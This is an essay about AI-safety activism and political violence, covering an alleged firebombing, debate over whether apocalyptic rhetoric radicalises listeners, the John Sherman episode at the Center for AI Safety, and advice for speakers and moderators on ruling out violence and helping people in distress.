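The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that the attack led some Silicon Valley figures to accuse AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups and is critical of them, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if no speaker mentions violence. She also sees a warning in an episode from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices.

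PauseAI replies that frightened people look for something to do, and that without organised movements they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly wants to "give people something other than violence to do". Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence against oil executives that one would expect if warnings about existential stakes reliably radicalised people. It gives no figures, and the two cases differ, partly because few people believe that stopping a handful of oil executives would save the world.

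Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, takes a position between the two. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and he distinguishes people who want regulation from those who want to destroy technology by force. He also warns that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to breaking machines.

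Moreno-Gama's case fits each of these accounts. If the allegations are true, he heard alarming messages and then acted violently, as Weiss-Blatt would predict. He was never an active member of a group, which fits PauseAI's argument. But he knew about lawful groups and could use their forums, so having an outlet wasn't enough. And if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, another subject might have taken AI's place in his thinking.

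Even the frequency of such attacks is hard to estimate from one case. If attacks occur independently at some average rate, a single attack is compatible with an average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 over the same period. To learn whether the warnings contribute to attacks, a researcher would also need the rate among similar people who never heard them. An experiment could provide some evidence by showing people a message about extinction, with or without a lawful action at the end, and asking how far they approve of violence. But it would measure only attitudes, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit any.

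The evidence is weak, but that doesn't excuse careless language. A speaker who believes that extinction is likely can say so and give her reasons. She can leave out countdowns and the suggestion that anyone who isn't taking drastic action doesn't care, since neither supports her argument.

#### John Sherman and the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, according to Transformer. Sherman wants AI safety to become a broad popular movement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman has said he regrets the words and meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down once it learned of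 the risk.

He may well have meant that. But a podcaster can't choose which listeners take a figure of speech literally, or explain it to them afterwards. The Center's decision meant losing an experienced communicator whose job was to reach the public, but keeping him would have made it harder to tell a legislator, or an angry 20-year-old, that the Center rules out violence.

### What a speaker should do

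Every talk that presents AI as a threat to human life should rule out violence aloud, before anyone asks. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) is a good model. In it Anthony Aguirre calls the attack "utterly indefensible" and adds no "but" about the company's conduct. A speaker could say:

> "Threatening or hurting anyone over this is wrong, whoever they work for. If you're angry, there is something lawful you can do tonight, and I'll help you start."

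She should put the moral reason against violence first, because a flat rule leaves less room for argument. Violence would also discredit the people trying to get a law passed, but someone who believes that everyone is about to die may think his case is an exception to that strategic argument.

Peaceful lawbreaking, such as blocking a doorway, is a separate question from violence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch told Goldman that she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law, although Stop AI describes itself as nonviolent. A speaker who treats a sit-in like a firebombing will lose the trust of listeners who see the difference. The speaker can still advise newcomers to stay within the law, because they could lose a visa or a career if arrested and have had only an hour to think about it.

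The lawful action has to be available that evening, and an angry listener may need something more sociable than filling in a form. A local meeting next week, with the name of someone who will be there, gives them people to talk to, who may also notice if they stop coming or begin to talk differently.

Some listeners will be in distress, and very few of them are a danger to anybody. The speaker can announce from the stage that she and a colleague will stay for half an hour afterwards. If someone seems desperate, she should speak to them privately and ask directly whether they are thinking of harming themselves or anyone else. Asking about suicide does not give a person the idea. Listeners in the United States can call or text 988, and those in Britain and Ireland can ring Samaritans on 116 123. If anyone is in immediate danger, the speaker should call the emergency services, even if she promised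 to keep the conversation private.

Stop AI faced this problem in November 2025, when its co-founder disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the group warned the AI companies' security staff and published a statement that he might be a danger to himself or others. The statement also told him "We care about you" and asked him to let the group know he was safe. The group put warning the people at risk first, without treating him as an enemy.

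Moderators of online forums have less information about a person than someone in the same room would. Stop AI gave the right answer to the question about speaking of violence, but an unusual question from a new member is also a reason to find out more. A moderator who sees that question again should say yes, then ask in a private message why the person wants to know and how they are. She should keep a copy of the exchange and show it to a colleague the same day.
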